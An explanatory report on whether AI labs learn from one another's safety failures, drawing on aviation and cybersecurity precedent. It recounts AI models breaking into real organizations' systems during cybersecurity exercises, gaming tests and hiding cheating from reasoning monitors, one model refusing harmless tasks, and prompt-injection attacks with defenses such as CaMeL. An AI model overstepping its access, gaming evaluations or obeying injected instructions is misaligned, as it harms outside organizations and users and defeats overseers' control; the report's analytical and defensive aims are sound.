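The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order them. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft in the United States without complying. An airline therefore gets the fix even if it hasn't studied its competitors' accidents. Companies that used React, by contrast, could decide whether to install the patch for React2Shell.

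A binding order is only as effective as the remedy it requires. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive within nine days. It required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but left the dangerous flight control software in place. In March 2019, the same software forced down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The directive had reached every airline quickly, but it relied on pilots to cope with a flaw that Boeing should have removed.

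These arrangements work in aviation partly because many airlines fly identical aircraft, so one repair fits them all, and because a crash is impossible to overlook. Software companies that make the same mistake in different programs can share the principle behind a repair, but often not the repair itself.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried to copy part of this system for computer security. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in February 2022. Officials often compared it with the NTSB, but it was a much weaker body:

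| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Full-time, with professional investigators | Part-time, from government and industry |
| Position | Independent agency | Part of Homeland Security |
| Evidence | Can issue subpoenas | Relied on cooperation |
| After a report | The FAA can order repairs | No regulator could order repairs across the software industry |

Some board members had a conflict of interest because they worked for competitors of the companies under review. They could step aside from a case, but the board then lost their expertise.

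The board still produced useful work. Its first report, in July 2022, examined a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that a vast number of programs use to record events. An attacker could send text that made the library fetch and run hostile code. The board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer.

The board's April 2024 report is the most relevant to how defences spread. It covers an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials by forging login tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The key dated from 2016. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage, and it had no system for replacing them automatically. The board found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. It judged the intrusion preventable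 and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

This known defence hadn't spread from one large company to another, and outsiders would have had trouble discovering that without an investigation. Two months later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. That was a better response than many reports receive, but it depended on Microsoft's willingness and on public pressure.

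In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that broke into several American telephone companies. The 2021 order that created the board stayed in force, but by the end of 2025 the department had appointed no new members and the board had published nothing on the attacks. Telephone companies that had escaped the attacks had to learn what they could from general government guidance and the news.

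## Which AI safety failures have recurred from one lab to the next?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that an AI model had broken into another organization's computers during a cybersecurity exercise. Most of the break-ins happened before there was any announcement to learn from. The labs also announced them in a very different order from the one in which they happened, which made it look as if each lab had ignored the one before it.

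### What counts as recurrence

For a second failure to show that a lesson didn't spread, it must have the same cause as the first and happen at a different organization, after the first is public or known to that organization. Suppose the widget shop publishes an account of its SQL injection flaw in March. If a rival shop introduces the same flaw in June, the lesson either didn't reach its programmers or didn't change what they did. If the rival introduced the flaw in January and only discovered it in June, its programmers couldn't have learned from the account in time. Much of the flawed Java code that researchers found in 2015 was probably also written before the lesson was available.

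A late announcement may only mean that a lab was slow to notice or disclose a problem, so the date of the failure matters more than the date of the announcement. Labs don't always publish when the failure happened.

Deciding whether two failures have the same cause is harder, because almost any two will match if the description is vague enough. "A model misbehaved in an exercise" describes nearly all the incidents of 2026, while "somebody left this setting wrong on this machine" describes only one. A reasonable rule is that two failures share a cause if the same remedy would have prevented both. Parameterized queries would have protected both shops, so by this rule their flaws share a cause.

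### Break-ins during cybersecurity exercises

Before releasing a model, labs measure how well it can attack computers to learn what safeguards it needs. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. Labs usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, so they can see everything it can do. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model can't attack computers outside it.

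Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covers four incidents involving Claude models. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

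OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar incidents in Irregular's exercises. Two other cases from the same summer had nothing to do with Irregular:

| Whose exercise, and whose models | When the models acted | When the public learned | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, Anthropic (early Opus 4.6) | January | September | Misconfiguration |
| Irregular, Anthropic (three other models) | April onward | 30 July | Misconfiguration |
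| Irregular, Google | May | 18 September | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI's own | July | 21 July | Models exploited an unknown flaw |
| UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI | 25–28 July | 4 August | Testers allowed it |
| Irregular, OpenAI | By 29 July | 4 August | Misconfiguration |
| Irregular, Meta | Before 30 July | 5 August | Misconfiguration |

Google was the last of the four labs to confirm a break-in, but its models had broken in about two months before the OpenAI attack that started the public discussion. Google learned of the incidents at the end of July and didn't think it had to announce them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

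Other incidents reported that autumn had also begun months earlier. Willison (2026), a running log by the programmer Simon Willison, includes an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and edits that OpenAI agents made to public wikis. Both began in May, before July's warnings, but did not become public until September or later, so somebody following the news could easily have thought that the labs were ignoring those warnings.

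### One supplier and four labs

The break-ins in Irregular's exercises fail the recurrence test. In Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's first announcement on 30 July. If so, the OpenAI and Meta incidents must also have happened before then, although neither lab has given a date for its run. Irregular itself learned of the problem only when Anthropic told it on 27 July, and it told OpenAI two days later. (Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular informed all four labs, but by Anthropic's account the news went from Anthropic to Irregular.)

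Four labs had the same problem because they had hired the same supplier, Irregular, much as some of the ShadowMQ flaws spread through copied code. A repair at Irregular protected all four. Only a log showing that one of the labs ran the exercise after it had been warned would change this conclusion. The full retrospective that Meta promised in August could settle Meta's case by giving the date it ran the exercise (Fortune, 2026).

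It is less clear that there was only one fault. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, in which its engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real website. OpenAI (2026) describes the same coincidence in its own incident. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular called Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

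But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three different scenarios. In one of them, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 real ones. Google's models entered three companies, while Irregular mentions only two websites in its account of the scenario. Perhaps Irregular counts the open connection as one issue, regardless of how many scenarios it affected. Either way, the labs' incidents fail the recurrence test because of their dates.

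The fault did cause repeated incidents at Irregular and Anthropic, from January to at least April. Neither company had noticed the January incident, so neither could learn from it. Such incidents were hard to spot because the logs of any hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity. They were also rare. Irregular says they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

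Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the January case, which Anthropic discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also tried to contact the organizations affected by the first three incidents and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

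### OpenAI's escape and the British exercise

The OpenAI case had a different cause. OpenAI had given its models no direct connection to the internet, only access to a program that fetched software packages for them (OpenAI, 2026). The models used a previously unknown flaw in that program to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the exercise. The fix for one case wouldn't have prevented the other, since Irregular needed to close an open connection and OpenAI needed to repair the package program. Anthropic's cases would therefore fail the recurrence test even if they had happened later.

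It is harder to judge whether the exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counts as a recurrence. It began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

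AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. This is why ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* argues against treating the summer's incidents as one repeated failure. OpenAI's containment broke, Irregular had a wrong setting, and AISI had granted overly broad permissions. An organization that confuses these failures could easily fix the wrong problem.

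Live monitoring, by a person or an automated system, might have helped in every case by stopping the agents when they first attacked a real system. Anthropic says live monitoring would have revealed its problem sooner. AISI had no monitor built for the exercise, and its general security system raised the alarm only on the fourth day. AISI also says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

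If the cause was a powerful model working with its safeguards off and nobody watching, AISI's exercise passes the recurrence test, because it happened at another organization after OpenAI's case was public. It barely passes, since four days is very little time for a public body to change how it works. It would help to know whether AISI's staff discussed OpenAI's announcement before they started.

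A second possible warning apparently never reached AISI. On Friday 24 July, Anthropic identified the incident in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. The next day, AISI started running the same model with open internet access. Anthropic informed Irregular and the affected companies on Monday and the public on Thursday, two days after AISI stopped its exercise. AISI's report doesn't mention any warning from Anthropic. A warning that Friday might have led AISI to wait, although Anthropic had only just found the evidence.

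### Was the exercise or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to do what its developers intend. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. By September, it had changed its view and also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

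The change came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and altered what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the preceding history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the model's commitment to the task had affected its judgement.

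If these habits caused the incidents, the incidents could still be a recurrence of a known alignment failure, even though they don't count as a repeated configuration error. Anthropic had described milder forms of both habits in earlier system cards, the reports that labs publish about new models. OpenAI likewise described its own models as "hyperfocused" on solving the exercise.

But models from different labs didn't all behave the same way. Google says Gemini ended each intrusion when it worked out that the company was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but kept attacking, because it assumed the target was part of the exercise. Behaviour also varied widely within one lab. In a reconstruction with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

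We can't tell from this whether the failures in different labs' models share a cause. Anthropic searched its own training data and couldn't find a single root cause even for Mythos 5. To compare labs, someone would have to run all their models through the same reconstruction and find out how each lab trained them. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is in a good position to do this because OpenAI and Anthropic both asked it to review their incidents, and AISI planned to do the same.

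### Assistants that leak data through images and links

Prompt injection, the attack behind the GitLab flaw, makes a model follow instructions that someone other than its user has planted, for example in an email or on a web page. If an assistant reads those instructions, the attacker may be able to make it misuse whatever access the user has given it.

Attackers commonly use images to steal data through prompt injection. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to end the summary with an image from the attacker's website and to include Alice's bank balance in the image's address. If the assistant complies, her browser automatically requests the image, so the attacker's server receives the balance. A link can carry the same information, but Alice has to click on it.

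This leak depends on both prompt injection and the product team's ordinary decision to let the application load images from any address the model writes. Preventing prompt injection altogether is much harder than restricting image loading to approved websites, which would stop this kind of leak. Image leaks are a good case for the recurrence test because this simple fix has existed from the beginning.

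The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the problem in several products:

| Product | Reported to the company | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Chat | April 2023 | June 2023 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | April 2023 | Partly, in December 2023 |
| Google's Bard | September 2023 | October 2023 |

Bard's leak counts as a recurrence because Google launched the risky combination after public warnings, whereas ChatGPT and Bing Chat had already been built when Rehberger reported the flaw to their makers. By the summer of 2023, he had publicly described the leaks in both products. In September, Google connected Bard, its assistant at the time, to users' email and documents. Rehberger and two other researchers then showed that a shared document could make Bard leak a user's conversation through an image, with the same cause as the earlier leaks.

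Google's engineers may well have known about the danger, because Bard already restricted where images could come from. But the approved sources included a Google service on which anyone could run their own code, so an attacker could collect the data there. The engineers had probably applied a known lesson incompletely, as SGLang's maintainers did when they replaced pickle in some places but not others.

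In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A hostile email could make Copilot leak private data through an image. Copilot had a filter for suspicious links and a list of approved image sources, but the researchers found a way around both. This doesn't count as recurrence between organizations, because Microsoft had already fixed the same kind of leak in its own Bing Chat.

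Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three later flaws in Google's Gemini assistants that also exposed private data. Google had fixed them by 30 September 2025, the date OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) gives for the case. One attack planted instructions in activity logs read by an assistant for Google's cloud customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*.

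Another flaw let an attacker make Gemini's browsing tool send the data out directly, without displaying an image or a link. The remedy for the Bard flaw, a list of approved image sources, can't stop that, so under the shared-remedy rule this flaw isn't a recurrence of Bard's. It would be a recurrence of another company's failure if that company had already described a leak through its own browsing tool.

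### Models that game their grading

Labs train models partly by setting them tasks and rewarding high scores. If the score doesn't measure exactly what the developers want, the model may learn to get a high score without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. In a famous example that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described for OpenAI in December 2016, a boat-racing program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

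Clark and Amodei later helped to found Anthropic. In February 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model sometimes wrote code that simply returned the answers its tests expected, instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking in training. The following month, OpenAI reported that one of its own reasoning models had learned to make tests pass without writing working code. (OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of ChatGPT that spring involved a related problem, a reward based partly on users' approval.)

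Anthropic's case clearly passes the recurrence test in a broad sense, because the same general weakness appeared at a different organization. Anthropic was also unusually well informed about the problem, since two of its founders had described it eight years earlier.

But there is no shared remedy. OpenAI could have fixed the boat game by changing how it awarded points, but this wouldn't have helped with Claude's programming tasks. A lab may train a model on thousands of tasks, each scored in its own way, and any of them may have a loophole. The developers are in much the same position as the programmers Kern describes, who understand SQL injection but have to get every query right. Reward hacking at a second lab is therefore weak evidence that labs don't learn from one another, because knowing about the problem doesn't give them a reliable way to prevent it.

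It's difficult to say whether the 2026 break-ins are the same kind of failure. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to an exercise, which is a way of gaming it. Willison suspects that the models were still in training and that they persisted because of the reward for solving the exercise. He presents this as a guess, based on OpenAI's mention of a training run and a reward signal.

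Anthropic looked for a similar explanation in its own training and found examples of models explaining away inconvenient evidence. This behavior didn't become more common as training went on, so the tasks don't seem to have rewarded it directly. More alignment training reduced it. Judging whether the two labs' failures share a cause would require details of each lab's tasks and scoring.

Accidentally rewarding a model's reasoning is a failure that would be easier to compare across labs. Developers read what a model writes while it works through a problem, partly to catch bad intentions. This works less well if the model has learned that some thoughts lower its score. In research published in March 2025, OpenAI deliberately penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it. A lab could accidentally cause the same damage if a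 bug in its training software passes the reasoning to the program that awards the score.

Such a bug is much more like an ordinary software flaw than reward hacking in general is, because it has a specific location in the code, a date and a fix. To tell whether it had recurred, we would need to know when the first lab described it, when the second lab's training run began, and how the model's reasoning reached the scoring program in each case. A system card that reports only the mistake and the affected model doesn't give enough information to judge. If the causes matched, the second lab could use the first lab's fix almost unchanged, such as an automated check that stops training whenever the scoring program receives any of the model's reasoning.

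## Can AI failures be designed out as SQL injection was?

A check that stops training whenever the scoring program receives a model's reasoning would work much like Google's TrustedSqlString. Engineers build it once, and it protects every later training run. It's tempting to hope that most AI failures can be handled this way. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies have nearly eliminated SQL injection where their tools enforce a complete fix.
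2. AI failures fall into classes too.
3. Labs could therefore nearly eliminate those classes by building the fixes into their tools.

Google's record supports the first step. But the conclusion also requires each class of AI failure to have a complete fix that a tool can enforce, and the second step doesn't establish that. Flaws in a software class usually share a remedy because they share a cause, but AI failures are mostly named for their symptoms. Sycophancy, for example, means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. It is more like the category "leaks customer records", which can result from SQL injection, a missing permission check or a stolen password, and no single default prevents all of those.

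Prompt injection is a fairer test of the argument, because it looks so much like SQL injection.

### Why prompt injection has no parameterized query

Suppose a recruiter's program asks a language model to judge job applications:

```
prompt = "Score whether this CV meets our requirements: " + cv
```

A job applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for an interview. As in the login form, the programmer has pasted a stranger's text into a command. In 2023 the NCSC thought this kind of attack, called prompt injection, might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025 it was more pessimistic. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the recruiting example in *Prompt injection is not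 SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix.

Parameterized queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far. When a recruiter gives it an instruction and a CV, both are part of that sequence. Developers can put markers around the CV, and labs can train the model not to follow instructions between them, but training doesn't guarantee this behavior, so a cleverly written CV may still get the model to follow its instructions.

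David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks they should assume that a language model will sometimes be tricked, and limit the damage. He recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers could then do only what its developers would let a stranger do.

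Training might still make models so reliable that the missing boundary hardly matters, and recent results are impressive. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. But a perfect score in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out a success rate as high as 2.3%, because an attack that works that often would still fail in all of them about once in twenty such tests.

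The attack success rate also depends heavily on what the model is doing. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first try and 78.6% had worked by the 200th. With safeguards, the last figure was 57.1%. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can send someone 200 emails for free and needs only one to work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap between attacks typed into a chat and attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attackers in a public competition succeeded against all 13 models they tried.

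David C also gives a reason to act early. He says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after most websites had come to depend on SQL, and that better defaults made the flaw rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins. He worries that companies are now adding language models to most applications in the same way.

### How CaMeL handles an email task

A program can restrict what a fooled model can do, even if nobody can stop the model from being fooled. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Its co-authors include Christoph Kern, whose account of risky operations helps explain why SQL injection persists. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models.

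Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her inbox and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. An ordinary assistant reads the inbox and then decides what to do, so a hostile email can influence the decision. CaMeL has a planning model decide first. It sees Alice's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her email, and it writes a short program. This one adapts an example by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

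```
emails  = read_inbox()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", emails)
send_email(address, "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes the emails to a separate, quarantined model, which can return an answer but can't use tools.

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never receives that instruction. The quarantined model might try to follow it, but the attack fails because that model has no way to send anything and the program has no line that forwards the inbox.

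An attacker might send a subtler email that gives the attacker's own address as Bob's new one. The program would run as planned but send the message to the attacker. To guard against this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against security rules before it uses a tool. A strict rule could forbid sending anything to an address found in an email. That would stop the attacker, but it would also block Alice's honest request, because Bob's real address came from the same inbox. A looser rule could allow the meeting time to be sent to anyone and block only private documents.

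Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check some rules before the program starts. The strict rule would reject Alice's plan before the assistant opened any email, and the planning model could use the reason for the rejection to try again. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system even closer to TrustedSqlString, in which all code that an agent writes has to pass a type checker, whatever the agent has read.

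CaMeL is therefore consistent with the NCSC's argument, and David C recommends such designs. He and the system designers agree that the model can still be confused. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this design approach to that of an operating system, which doesn't trust the programs it runs and enforces its security rules from outside them.

### The same mistake between agents

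Many products now use several agents, one of which hands out work to the others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that such a system can be open to attack even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They asked one to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, summarised it and passed it to a third agent, which could send messages. In simplified form, the coordinator's last step was:

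```
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The summary retained that instruction, and the third agent's planning model treated it as part of its own instructions and added a step that sent the email.

This is concatenation again, in a system built to prevent the equivalent mistake. The repair resembles a parameterized query too:

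```
notification_agent("Send the summary to Julie on Slack.", summary)
```

The planning model reads only the instruction, and the summary travels separately. The extended version, multi-CaMeL, doesn't leave this to the coordinator's good habits, because its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on something a tool has returned. (The current software can miss some indirect dependencies, so its enforcement isn't yet perfect.)

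### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions with five models, using 949 attacks and 97 harmless tasks for each. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
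| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. On average, the success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. (Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a test of prompt injection, so its completion figures cover only the other 45.)

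The strongest models lose much less task performance, but the loss is still considerable. GPT-5.5 completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, with no measured gain in security because every attack had already failed without it. Multi-CaMeL may still be worth using because these attacks were fixed in advance, while a real attacker adapts. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that many defences that work well against fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones, while designs that restrict the agent's actions tend to remain more effective.

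The researchers ran these tests without any security rules, so the figures measure only the protection that planning first provides. A company that added a rule about recipients would have a more secure system, but the system might complete fewer tasks.

Most of the tasks failed because the planning model had to write its plan before seeing the data. If Alice asks her assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email says, the plan depends on the contents of the email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks work best on vague requests like this, so CaMeL is hardest to use on the tasks where the assistant is most vulnerable.

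Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at it before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare branches in advance for what might appear, such as a cookie notice. With five attempts at each task, their system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. An attacker couldn't add actions but could choose among the planned ones. In one attack, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to the attacker's website.

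Partial copies of the design may not help. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea to agents that type commands into a computer, without rebuilding the whole system, and found no clear improvement in security. Another control, Progent, also brought no clear benefit, and it reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply only to the paper's own adaptations, but a product team in a hurry might well build something similar.

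Other designs need help from outsiders. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent whose guarantees depend on each website's owner labelling the parts of a page that strangers can write. GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit each needed 15 to 30 labelling rules. That isn't much work, but the website's owner has to do it to protect somebody else's assistant, which is the kind of incentive problem Anderson described.

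Programmers lose almost nothing by switching to parameterized queries to prevent SQL injection, but a company that makes CaMeL the default will have an assistant that fails at some tasks a competitor's can do.

### Deception, sycophancy and other learned behaviour

A model can deceive or flatter its user without an attacker prompting it to, so there may be no hostile text to keep away from the planning model. A compiler can check where a sentence came from, but not whether it is honest. Labs mostly try to reduce these failures with more training.

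Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find effective training methods. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures in small open models:

| Model | Failures |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Sycophancy, prompt injection, reward hacking |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Power seeking, hallucination |
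| Phi-4-mini | Jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests), privacy violations |
| Olmo-3-7B | Social bias, concealing uncertainty |
| Gemma-2-2B | Deception |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and read the others' results. The score was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. For example, if a model was honest in 40% of test cases and training raised this to 91%, the method closed 85% of the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve results on all of them to score above zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

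The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents never saw and in almost all of the open-ended simulated conversations. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, much as a rushed patch may protect one input and leave nearby ones vulnerable.

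Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could try many methods and keep the best, whereas the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. For sycophancy, two runs of the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Even closing 85% of the gap would leave the model in the example above dishonest in 9% of cases.

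Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, so a lab with a modest budget could probably repeat the work.

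But a lab can't install the result as it would install a safe database library. The researchers got the method to work on larger models by training those models with it, and they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive later training on other tasks. TrustedSqlString stays in Google's code until somebody removes it, while an old failure can return in a new model without anyone intending it. For instance, Anthropic found regressions in how its newer models responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of the problem by changing the model's instructions on claude.ai, and planned to address it in training for future models.

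The measurements also have to be trustworthy. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. Usually the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Defaults, procedures and warnings

Some AI failures have a complete fix that can be made a default. An application can load images only from approved addresses, which stops the leaks through images that Rehberger found. A multi-agent system can keep a tool's output out of another agent's instructions. Other companies can adopt such fixes as code or settings without their developers needing to know about the original incident.

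Deception and sycophancy are among the failures that labs can currently make rarer but not eliminate. The lesson from these failures is a procedure that covers the training method, the benchmarks to run, the side effects to look for and how often the failure still happened afterward. A lab needs skilled staff and computing power to follow the procedure, and has to repeat it for every new model. Because some failures will remain, the lab should also monitor the model in use.

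Other failures are hard even to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so one that lies less often in tests may have become either more honest or better at recognising them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

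A lab can usefully share only a warning about such a failure. A good warning would describe what the model did, under what conditions, and which explanations the lab couldn't rule out. If other labs can reproduce the failure from that description, someone can build a test for it, and researchers can then start looking for a way to make it rarer.

Prompt injection fits more than one of these groups. If an assistant can plan its task in advance, a default can stop hostile text from adding new actions. False information in an email can still mislead it, and better training and monitoring only make that less likely. A company that wrongly believes prompt injection has a complete fix may give its assistant access to everything, while one that has heard it can never be fixed may skip useful defenses, such as restricting where images come from.

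## What could carry safety lessons between AI labs?

AI labs might learn about each other's tested fixes or warnings through an industry forum, incident-reporting laws, public databases, outside researchers, tests of each other's models, or government testers. Some of these channels carry useful detail, but none requires a lab to change anything in response to another lab's report.

An invented case makes the channels easier to compare. Engineers at a lab called Northgate discover that for six weeks their training has had the bug described earlier, which lets the scoring program see the model's reasoning. Their model now cheats on some programming tasks without mentioning it in its reasoning. Northgate fixes the bug and adds an automated check for it. The model has hurt nobody and hasn't accessed anyone else's computers. Kestrel, a rival lab, has the same bug and hasn't noticed.

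### The Frontier Model Forum

The most direct route from Northgate to Kestrel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members, the other two being Amazon and Meta. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

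- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Reporting under this agreement is voluntary. Information that one member shares goes only to other members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that they may use it only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, tests and monitoring.

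According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should handle questions about biology and hacking when the answers could be used for good or harm. It reports "concrete" improvements at member firms but doesn't name any lab that made a change, so outsiders can't judge how much the sharing has achieved.

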